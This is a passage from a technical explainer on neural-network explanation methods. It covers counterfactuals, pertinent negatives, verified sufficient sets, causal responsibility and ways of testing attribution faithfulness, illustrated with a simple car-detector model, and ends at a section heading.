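c · max{ Pred(x₀ + δ)_t₀ − max_{i≠t₀} Pred(x₀ + δ)ᵢ, −κ } + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

The first term falls as another class's score rises relative to that of t₀, and stops falling once the other class leads by κ. The next two terms keep the addition small. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary inputs, so the last term penalises results that look unlike the training data. The constants c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms. For a pertinent positive, the method uses δ in place of x₀ + δ and swaps the two scores in the first term.

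For a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5. This differs from a negative attribution, which marks something already in the picture that counts against the class. The method needs a value that means "absent", such as black for the background of a digit, so a baseline must still be chosen.

Dhurandhar and colleagues say that one can almost always find both parts of the explanation. But the car detector has no pertinent negative at (1, 1, 1), because every input is at its maximum and adding more can't lower the score. Suppose we add a fourth input, a bus-stop sign, that lowers F by 1 when present, and the picture has no sign. The missing sign is then a pertinent negative, because adding it would lower the score from 1.5 to 0.5 and reverse the decision.

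A pertinent positive is weaker than a sufficient set because the method tests it against a single background, whereas a sufficient set has to work with every possible background. In this example, one headlight in an otherwise empty picture still scores 1, so it is a pertinent positive, but it no longer guarantees a "yes" because someone could add the sign.

### The smallest change that reverses the decision

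*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes how the input would have to differ to get another result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without having to learn how the model works.

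Their method looks for a changed input x′ by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the original input x. In practice, they increase λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum is over the features, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much it varies in the data. Dividing by it makes a change of the same size add less to the distance in features that vary a lot. Adding absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the explanation shorter.

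Wachter and colleagues tested several distances on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. With plain squared differences, the method gave race values such as 0.3 and −1, although the data contained only 0 for white and 1 for black. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, one student's counterfactual had a negative grade average. With the distance above and the same restriction, the answers were more sensible. The only changes were a different exam score for every student and a change of race to white for the black students.

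This is clear evidence that the network used race, but the white students couldn't have learned it from their own explanations. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged doesn't show that the feature was irrelevant.

The choice of distance matters in the same way for the car detector. If we add absolute differences, the smallest change that reverses the decision dims the headlights until their total brightness is just below 0.5 and leaves the road alone. Any split of the dimming between the two headlights gives the same distance. If we add squared differences, the smallest change lowers each headlight to about 1/3 and the road to about 2/3. The road affects the first answer even though it stays the same, because it determines how far the headlights have to dim. Without it, a total brightness just below 1 would be enough.

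The method also treats features as independent, so a counterfactual might involve someone earning more while keeping the same job and working hours, which may be impossible. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because an accurate causal model is hard to build and explain, and because people can also use counterfactuals to check for errors in the data, where a single wrong entry is plausible.

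Counterfactuals work less well for photographs. The smallest change that reverses a classifier's decision is often too faint to see, and researchers who study attacks on classifiers call it an *adversarial perturbation*. Wachter and colleagues consider these perturbations counterfactuals, and they concluded that images needed further research before anyone could rely on such explanations. Although their paper is titled "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box", they ran the search with an optimiser that follows gradients, so their method needs more than queries to the model.

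### Sets with a guarantee

In 2018, Shih, Choi and Darwiche proposed explaining a decision with a *minimal* sufficient set of inputs, which guarantees the decision without exception but would no longer do so if any one input were removed from the set. They worked with Bayesian networks, which represent probabilities as a graph, and Ignatiev and colleagues soon applied the idea to small neural networks.

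*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard search for a set of inputs that is enough to guarantee the decision. The search starts with all the inputs in the set and tests them one at a time. If the decision is still guaranteed when an input is allowed to vary, the search drops that input from the set. Otherwise, it keeps the input.

On the car detector, suppose the search tries to free the first headlight, then the second, then the road. It can free the first headlight because the second still guarantees a "yes". It then has to keep the second, but it can free the road. The result is {x₂}. If the search had started with the second headlight, the result would have been {x₁}. These are the only two minimal sufficient sets.

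To reverse the decision, we have to change both headlights. This follows from a general *duality* between sufficient and reversing sets, which Ignatiev and colleagues used to connect explanations with counterexamples. A reversing set must share at least one input with every sufficient set, because otherwise the sufficient set it missed would keep its values and the decision couldn't change. The minimal reversing sets are therefore the sets that include at least one input from every minimal sufficient set and have no unnecessary members. The same is true with sufficient and reversing sets swapped.

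For the car detector, {x₁, x₂} is the only minimal reversing set. The road, x₃, appears in neither type of set, although it contributes 0.5 to the score, because the sets explain the "yes" while the 0.5 helps explain the score. The duality also shows that no single input was necessary, since an input that could reverse the decision alone would have to belong to every sufficient set, and none does.

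### From samples to proof

A query-only method can find strong evidence that a set is sufficient, but it usually can't prove it. If 1,000 random copies all get the same decision, we can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.3% of such copies. Exceptions could still exist, and they could be much more common among inputs that the sampling rarely produces. Testing every combination would determine whether the set is sufficient, but this is feasible only if each input is either on or off and few are free to vary.

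To prove that a set of inputs is sufficient, we need the network's weights and a *verifier*, a program that calculates the possible outputs when the inputs vary over a given range. Suppose we fix the first headlight at 1 and let the other two inputs take any value from 0 to 1. In the network that computes the headlight term as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the value inside the ReLU lies between −1 and 0, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the headlight term is 1. Adding the road term gives a score between 1 and 1.5, which proves that {x₁} is sufficient.

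The same calculation fails on the network that computes the headlight term as x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), although its outputs are identical. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 2, and the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. If we treat these ranges as unrelated, the headlight term could be anywhere from 0 to 2. A verifier that tracked how the two quantities depend on each other would show that the term is always 1. The way a network computes its outputs can therefore affect how easily we can prove that a set is sufficient, even though sufficiency itself depends only on the input-output map.

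When the bounds are too loose, many verifiers pick a ReLU that could be either on or off and treat the two cases separately. Each split can double the number of cases, which is why hard problems take so long.

Bassan and colleagues used a verifier to check explanations from Anchors on 100 images from each of three collections. The sets of inputs they gave were sufficient for 25% of the handwritten digits, 3% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and 17% of the traffic signs. These results are poor for anyone who needs a guarantee, which Anchors does not offer. Anchors accepts a set even if the decision changes in up to 5% of its randomly altered copies of the image, whereas the verifier rejects a set if any change within the permitted range alters the decision.

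### What a proof costs

For ReLU networks, deciding whether any change within a given range reverses the decision is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The standard search for a minimal sufficient set runs one such check per input. Finding the *smallest* sufficient set is harder still, because another minimal set might have fewer inputs. It is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general deep networks, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). Σ₂ᵖ problems involve two nested searches, here one over the possible sets and another over every way of changing the remaining inputs.

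In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) measured how much computation this takes on four networks. The table gives their averages for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The second column shows how much the brightness of each pixel outside the explanation could change, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Allowed change | ReLU units | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
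|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 0.1 | 20 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Two hidden layers of 50 units | 0.2 | 100 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| Three-layer convolutional | 0.25 | About 25,000 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| Seven-layer convolutional | 0.25 | About 230,000 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The largest network has up to 17 million parameters, and its training had made it resistant to small changes in the input. Even so, the explanation covers more than half of the picture and guarantees the decision only against limited changes in brightness. The figures for this network come from only three digits. An anchor for a photograph allows much larger changes, because a different photograph can replace everything outside the rule.

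Part of the problem is that verifiers run out of time. The usual approach keeps a pixel in the explanation whenever the verifier can't prove it safe to free, so a pixel may be there only because a check took too long. De Palma and colleagues list such pixels separately as "unknowns". For the largest network, the verifier found a change that reversed the decision for about 207 of the 457 pixels, and the other 249 or so were unknown. Separating them also speeds up the search, because the unknown pixels can vary in later checks, which makes a reversing change easier to find.

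Bassan and colleagues shorten the computation by merging units that behave alike, which produces a smaller network. They bound the error this introduces, so any set of inputs proved sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, they split some of the merged units and try again. This method cut the average time by 36% to 56%, but explaining a traffic-sign decision still took nearly three hours.

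A network with a simpler structure is much easier to explain. A *neural additive model* adds up the outputs of small networks that each take only one feature as input. Because the features don't interact, a verifier can check each small network separately. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that the number of checks then grows only logarithmically with the number of features. But such a model couldn't represent the two headlights, since the effect of each depends on the other. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* extends the approach to models with small groups of interacting features, for which finding the smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard again. Both papers note that verifiers still can't handle state-of-the-art networks.

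### Sharing responsibility for a decision

Chockler, Kroening and colleagues use a definition of *actual causality* by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl to explain image classifiers. Under this definition, something can be a cause even if removing it alone would make no difference, as long as removing it would make a difference after certain other changes. Its *responsibility* is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed first.

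For the car detector, masking the first headlight alone doesn't change the decision. If we mask the second headlight first, the decision is still "yes", but masking the first one then changes it to "no". This takes one prior change, so k is 1 and each headlight has a responsibility of 1/2. The road has a responsibility of 0 if we can only mask inputs completely. If we can also dim them, we can lower both headlights to 0.25, which leaves the score at exactly 1, and removing the road then reverses the decision. That takes two prior changes, so the road's responsibility would be 1/3.

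Calculating responsibility exactly for every pixel would take far too many queries. The method therefore divides the picture into a few regions, masks different combinations of them and estimates each region's responsibility. It subdivides the important regions and repeats the process with different random divisions. It then ranks the pixels by average responsibility and adds them to a blank picture, highest first, until the network gives the original class.

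This method needs only queries, so it works on networks far too large for a verifier. Bassan and colleagues group it with methods that save computation by redefining "sufficient". Like a pertinent positive, the final set of pixels is enough against one chosen background, and the network may react to the masking itself.

### One decision, many explanations

A decision can have very many valid explanations. If a network outputs "yes" whenever any 10 of 20 regions are visible, a picture that shows all 20 has 184,756 minimal sufficient sets. All of them are correct, but each includes only half of the evidence.

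A search usually returns just one of the sufficient sets, and which one can depend on a technical detail such as the order in which the search tries to free the inputs. De Palma and colleagues compared several orders on images of traffic signs. On the same network and images, the average explanation had 737 pixels with one order and 352 with another. A reader who saw only the larger sets might conclude that the network needed most of the picture.

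The shortest explanation isn't always the most useful to a person who wants to change a decision. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals and considering which features the person can change. An applicant might prefer paying off a debt to finding a better-paid job, even if the new job is the smaller change under the chosen distance measure. A lender may also pick the explanation that suits it best. If either a low income or a protected characteristic would have been enough for a refusal, the lender could truthfully cite the income and never mention the protected characteristic.

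## How can an explanation be tested?

Researchers usually can't check an explanation directly, because nobody has an independent record of which inputs a deep network used. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew what was important to the model, we wouldn't need to estimate it. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the network without them, randomise the network's weights, or build a network whose rule they already know.

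### Comparing heatmaps with human judgement

In the *pointing game*, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. The score is the share of hits. The test is easy to run on any collection of photographs that already has such boxes, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road under them. A faithful heatmap would lose points for marking the road, while a program that found cars without using the classifier would score very well.

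### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that don't depend on human judgement. The *deletion* test removes pixels, starting with those ranked most important, and records the probability of the class after each step. The *insertion* test starts with a blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second.

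The area under each curve summarises it as one number. For d features, it is

area = (1/d) · Σ f(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the input after i removals or additions, and the sum runs from i = 1 to d. A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

The car detector, F = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·x₃, shows how this works. Its two headlights are interchangeable, so there are only three different orders to test:

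| Order, most important first | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, headlight, headlight | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.17 |
| Headlight, headlight, road | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.67 | 1, 1, 1.5 | 1.17 |
| Headlight, road, headlight | 1.5, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.33 |

The last order scores best on insertion and worst on deletion. Researchers sometimes subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, but that score is 0.5 for all three orders.

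The order with the largest insertion area ranks one headlight first and an identical one last, because the second headlight adds nothing once the first is present. An explanation that ranks the headlights next to each other describes the detector better, but a method that searches for the largest insertion area will always score higher on this test.

Several recent methods optimise what the test measures. TRACE, Gu and colleagues' search for small sets of image regions, raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889 in one example. Ra-NEM, described in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), trains a second network to produce heatmaps, using an estimate of the area as the training target. The paper compared nine methods on 1,000 photographs and four classifiers. On average, insertion area minus deletion area was highest for Ra-NEM, at 0.494, compared with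 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients.

This result is fair if one accepts the curves as the definition of faithfulness, as the paper's title indicates, but it is weaker evidence that Ra-NEM explains the classifiers better. Møller and colleagues also measured how much of a picture each method had to remove before the predicted class changed. On ResNet50, this was 17% for Ra-NEM, 24% for RISE and 31% for integrated gradients. But this test isn't an independent check, because it sets pixels to zero, which is one of the three kinds of removal used to train Ra-NEM.

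The scores also depend on how the pixels are removed. In Møller and colleagues' test of another classifier, ConvNeXt, RISE led integrated gradients by 0.128 when random noise replaced the removed pixels, but by only 0.038 when blur did. The ranking of the three methods they compared stayed the same, which is reassuring. In all of these versions, though, the network may react to the unfamiliar picture, which is the main weakness of removal methods.

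### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve this problem by retraining the network on the altered pictures, so that they would no longer be unusual to it. In their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), they ranked the pixels of every training and test picture, replaced the top-ranked ones with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch and measured its accuracy. The better the ranking, the more accuracy should fall. They repeated this for 18 ways of ranking pixels, five removal levels and three collections of photographs, with five training runs each, for a total of 1,350 networks.

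ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%, but a network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore happened because the altered pictures were unfamiliar to the network, not because information was lost.

They also tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until the useful features started being removed.

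Plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and *guided backpropagation*, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU, all did worse than a random choice of pixels. Two methods related to SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the gradients from noisy copies of the image before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

One objection is that the retrained network isn't the one that the heatmaps explain. If we blank the first headlight in every picture and retrain the car detector, the new detector can rely on the second headlight, so the first will look unimportant. The new detector could also start using the number plate, even if the original ignored it. Hooker and colleagues accept that the two networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network. They also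 argue that testing several removal levels can reveal redundant evidence, because accuracy can drop suddenly when the last copy is removed.

A fall in accuracy can still be misleading. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give a counterexample with two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, where the correct label is the value of the first pixel. Suppose a badly trained network relies on the second pixel. A faithful heatmap would mark the second pixel, but a new network trained without that pixel could still read the label from the first. A heatmap that marks the first pixel whatever the network does would get a better ROAR score, because removing that pixel removes all information about the label. A heatmap can therefore score well by marking the pixels that determine the label, even if the network doesn't use them.

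The shape of the removed area also matters. Song and colleagues randomly removed half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle. Neither choice used any information about the network, but scattered missing pixels are easy to fill in from their neighbours.

This gives smooth heatmaps an advantage. Song and colleagues blurred heatmaps from several methods and ran ROAR again. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Replacing each value with the largest one nearby, another way of smoothing, improved it in 74. ROAD, a later variant of ROAR designed to reduce its confounding effects, gave similar results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had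 already reported that smoothing its heatmaps brought their ROAR score level with the best methods on small photographs.

The same bias may partly explain why squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did so well in the original ROAR experiments. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered across the picture.

### Randomising the network

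A heatmap can't explain what a network has learned if it stays the same when the learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests based on this idea. The first replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the new heatmaps with the original. The second trains a network on data with shuffled labels. This network can memorise the training set, but there is no real relationship between pictures and labels for it to learn, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

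Plain gradients passed both tests, as did *Grad-CAM*, which makes a coarse heatmap from the activations and gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps hardly changed no matter how many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that these heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in a picture and needs no training. Guided backpropagation often makes attractive heatmaps, probably because outlines are easy to recognise.

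For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on whether the comparison takes account of the signs of the heatmap values. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps by *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the pixels are in the same order in both, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. But when they ignored the signs, as many published heatmaps do, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers.

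This happens largely because multiplying by the input gives no credit to the black background of a handwritten digit, whatever the weights are. The strokes stand out even if the network can't recognize digits.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a program that ignored the network and drew a new random heatmap each time would pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also disputes some of the failures, arguing that the results depend on the pictures used. If a photograph contains a single object, the heatmaps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object because there is nothing else to highlight.

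To avoid this, *Revisiting Sanity Checks* used pictures that combine two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with only one of them determining the label. A trained network's heatmap should then mark only that object, while there is no reason for a random network's heatmap to favour it. Guided backpropagation passed this test as well as plain gradients did, so the paper concludes that such tests give no reason to prefer either method. This result doesn't refute the original finding that guided backpropagation is insensitive to randomised weights on ordinary photographs, but it shows that the same method can pass or fail depending on the pictures.

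### Networks with a known rule

The two-object pictures also provide a *planted ground truth*, since the researchers decided which object would determine the label. But a network trained on them might still have learned to rely on something else. B-XAIC, a 2025 chemistry benchmark with 50,000 molecules and seven tasks with known answers, has the same problem because it also uses trained networks. If a heatmap marks the wrong atoms, either the explanation method has failed or the network has learned a shortcut.

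Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, removed this ambiguity by setting networks' weights by hand. They built 14 networks, each of which detects one pattern of atoms in a molecule. The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules, including many chosen because they nearly contained the pattern. Because the rule each network follows is known, any error in an explanation's ranking of the atoms comes from the explanation method.

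They then checked whether seven explanation methods ranked every atom in the pattern above every atom outside it. Each network came in two versions that made the same decisions but differed in the final step. One took the largest value at any atom, and the other used a formula that works like a logical "or". Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly for 11 of the 14 patterns when the network used the "or" formula, but for only one when it took the largest value. Plain gradients did so for no patterns with the "or" formula and one with the largest value. A small change in how a network computes its score can therefore determine whether an explanation method succeeds, even if every decision stays the same.

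Knowing the weights also lets researchers find out why a method failed. In one molecule, integrated gradients gave a carbon atom outside the pattern more credit than some atoms inside it. Changing only this atom's input from zero to its normal value had no effect on the prediction. But integrated gradients increases all the atoms' inputs together, and on a short stretch of that path, close to the decision threshold, the extra carbon did raise the score. The method was accurate for these partial inputs, but they don't occur in real molecules.

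Knowing the rule doesn't fully settle which explanation is right. If a molecule contains two copies of the pattern, either is enough for the decision, just as either headlight is enough for the car detector. Matuszek and colleagues count the atoms in both copies as important. In the version that takes the largest value, gradients mark only one copy, so they count as wrong, though somebody looking for a sufficient set would accept that answer.

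The benchmark also can't show how common these failures are, because trained networks may work very differently from hand-built ones. Matuszek and colleagues strongly warn against using it to rank explanation methods. They recommend studying individual failures instead, which seems the best use of planted rules.

### When methods disagree

Most users don't have a known rule to check an explanation against, but they can compare several explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method per prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision. Nearly all thought the numbers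 the methods gave weren't comparable between methods.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top k:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

If one explanation of a loan refusal lists income and debt as the top two features and another lists income and age, their feature agreement is 1/2. Stricter measures count a shared feature only if it has the same sign, the same position, or both in the two explanations.

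They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets. Two were tables, one about criminal defendants and one about loan applicants. The others contained news articles and photographs. The amount of agreement varied greatly:

| Task | Methods compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants, 7 features | All pairs of the six methods | 10 of 15 pairs had negative rank correlations for several defendants |
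| News articles, top 11 words | Most pairs | Under 0.1 for words in the same position |
| Photographs, regions | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, pixels | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

Some of the disagreement follows a pattern. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This makes sense because the first pair measures how the score responds to a change in an input, and the second measures how much each input contributed to the score.

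The methods also seem to agree less when there are more features. Agreement was lower for the loan data, which has 20 features, than for the defendant data, and lower still for text. For the tables, agreement was similar or lower when the model was a neural network instead of a simpler logistic regression. This would make sense if the methods differ mainly in how they simplify a complicated function, because a function that is already nearly a weighted sum needs less simplifying.

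Krishna and colleagues then showed about 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When KernelSHAP produced one of the two explanations, people chose it 67% of the time. In 86% of the responses about how they resolved such conflicts, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. This part of the study was small and used a single dataset, but it suggests that people often choose between conflicting explanations by the reputation of the methods.

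*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that explanation methods agree more, and treats the amount of disagreement as something a developer can adjust. This could be useful if it produces a simpler network. But agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, since two methods that use the same unsuitable baseline can be wrong in the same way. Sarpong and Commey note that someone can deliberately make attributions misleading while barely changing the network's predictions.

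### Do the tests agree with each other?

The tests in this section give very different verdicts on the same methods:

| Test | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining after removal (Hooker and colleagues) | Worse than random | Worse than random |
| Randomised weights (Adebayo and colleagues) | Pass | Depends on whether signs count |
| Insertion minus deletion (Møller and colleagues) | Last of nine methods | Seventh of nine |
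| Hand-built networks, "or" version (Matuszek and colleagues) | Perfect for 0 of 14 patterns | Perfect for 11 of 14 |

The results in the last row support using integrated gradients, while those in the first support choosing pixels at random. The networks and data also differ between rows, so the choice of test isn't the only reason for the contrast. Hooker and colleagues, however, found a similar conflict using the same networks and photographs. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to work when the researchers removed pixels without retraining the networks, but all did worse than random rankings after retraining.

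The comparison by Møller and colleagues allows a more direct check, because it applies several measures to the same nine methods:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | Change under slight noise (lower is better) | Correlation after randomising weights (near 0 is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Information bottleneck attribution | 0.455 | 0.189 | −0.222 |
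| NEMt | 0.423 | 0.435 | 0.186 |
| RISE | 0.422 | 0.362 | −0.017 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.390 | 0.599 | −0.082 |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | 0.386 | 0.730 | 0.138 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 | 1.298 | 0.016 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.343 | 1.350 | 0.015 |
| Plain gradients | 0.294 | 1.332 | 0.075 |

The first two measures rank the methods almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. They don't necessarily confirm each other, because both may favor smooth heatmaps. A smooth heatmap tends to change little when noise is added to the picture, and it may also do well on removal tests because the areas it marks for removal are connected. Stability alone doesn't show that a heatmap explains a decision, since a heatmap that was the same for every picture would be perfectly stable.

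The third measure ranks the methods quite differently. When the methods are ordered by how close their scores are to zero, the rank correlation with the first measure is about −0.5. Grad-SHAP, which averages gradients over several baselines, is the best of the nine by this measure and the second worst by insertion and deletion. These correlations are rough because there are only nine methods and the averages don't all cover the same classifiers. It is also reasonable to treat randomisation as a pass-or-fail test, where small differences between the scores don't matter.

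These conflicts make it hard to choose a method from a ranking. A developer who wants to know whether a method's heatmaps can reveal a particular fault, such as reliance on a hospital's label in an X-ray, could train a similar network to have that fault and check whether the heatmaps reveal it. The result would apply only to that fault and kind of network, but it would be more relevant to the developer's question than an average score over 1,000 ordinary photographs.

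## What can attribution scores fail to reveal?

Attribution scores can fail to reveal how a model's output would respond if one feature changed. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a developer may want to know whether a classifier reacts to a hospital's label on an X-ray. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that scores from a large family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can be useless for answering such questions, even when the scores are computed without error.

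### The same score for opposite responses

Suppose a model has a single input x between 0 and 1. The baseline is 0 and the input to explain is 1. Any complete method must attribute the whole difference f(1) − f(0) to x, because there is no other feature. The table lists four such models and how each output changes when x drops from 1 to 0.9.

| Model | Attribution of x | Effect of lowering x to 0.9 |
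|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 1 | Output falls by 0.1 |
| f(x) = x(3 − 2x) | 1 | Output rises by 0.08 |
| f(x) = min(1, 2x) | 1 | No change |
| f(x) = 4x(1 − x) | 0 | Output rises by 0.36 |

The first three models have the same output at x = 1 and the same attribution, but each responds differently to the change. In the last row, x has an attribution of 0 even though the output responds to it more strongly than in any other row. The attribution depends only on the two ends of the range, while the user is asking about the slope near one end.

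Neural networks can compute functions like these. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75), which rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and falls to 1 at x = 1. At x = 1, the input also gets an attribution of 1, but lowering x slightly raises the output.

Averaging over many baselines doesn't solve the problem. For the input x = 1 and a baseline drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, f(x) = x gets an attribution of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The function 3x(3 − 2x) − 2 also outputs 1 at x = 1 and averages 0.5 over the baselines, so it gets the same attribution, even though it falls as x approaches 1.

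Two detectors can have the same attribution scores but respond in opposite directions to the same change in input. If we replace the road term in the car detector, F = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·x₃, with 0.5·x₃(3 − 2x₃), the attributions at (1, 1, 1) are still (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for both SHAP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline. But reducing the visible road, x₃, from 1 to 0.9 lowers the original detector's score from 1.5 to 1.45 and raises the new one's from 1.5 to 1.54.

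### Why a cleverer reading doesn't help

Interpreting the scores more carefully, for example by trusting only large ones or by looking at all the features together, does not avoid these mistakes. Bilodeau and colleagues show this by treating the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user sees the attributions and applies a rule to decide between two claims about the model, such as "raising this feature a little would raise the model's output" and "it would not". The rule can be as complicated as the user likes and may involve chance.

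*Sensitivity* is the probability that the rule answers "yes" when the correct answer is yes, and *specificity* is the probability that it answers "no" when the correct answer is no. Both are worst-case figures here, meaning the lowest probability over all the models for which that answer is correct. Someone who ignores the attributions and says "yes" with probability q has sensitivity q and specificity 1 − q, which add up to 1, so a useful rule needs a sum greater than 1.

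The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Linearity matters here for models that add up a separate function of each feature, where each feature must get the credit that its own function would get alone. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. For any rule based on the attributions, it then gives

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

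The proof generalises the one-input example. Consider models of the form

F(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Completeness and linearity together fix the attribution of feature j as fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline. Suppose one model's score rises with feature j near the input and another's falls. We can make their attributions for feature j match without changing either model near the input, by changing fⱼ elsewhere to raise or lower its average over the baseline. This works as long as the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about.

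The user's rule receives the same list of numbers for both models, so it must return "yes" with the same probability q for each. Its sensitivity is at most q, because "yes" is correct for the first model, and its specificity is at most 1 − q, because "no" is correct for the second, so the two sum to at most 1.

The theorem is about what a user can infer from the scores of an attribution method that is complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey appear to summarise it as a demonstration that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, but integrated gradients is both complete and linear, so those properties do not contradict each other.

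### How often the scores mislead

Because a worst case might be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average over a simple family of polynomials, and find that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Their proof only works if the baseline averages zero, a condition they don't state.

The rate depends heavily on the family of functions. Suppose f(x) = ax + bx², with a and b drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the input x = 1 is explained against a baseline of 0. The attribution, a + b, and the slope, a + 2b, then have opposite signs in only about 10% of cases. The figure of a quarter is therefore more useful as evidence that the failures aren't rare exceptions than as an estimate of how often they happen in trained networks.

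Bilodeau and colleagues tested five attribution methods on two tasks, finding a change that would improve the outcome (*recourse*) and identifying features that don't affect the output. They used eight datasets, with ten trained networks for each and 20 test inputs, for a total of 1,600 combinations of a network and an input. Results differed between tabular and image data, so the experiments don't provide a single error rate that applies to a new network.

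### What the theorem doesn't rule out

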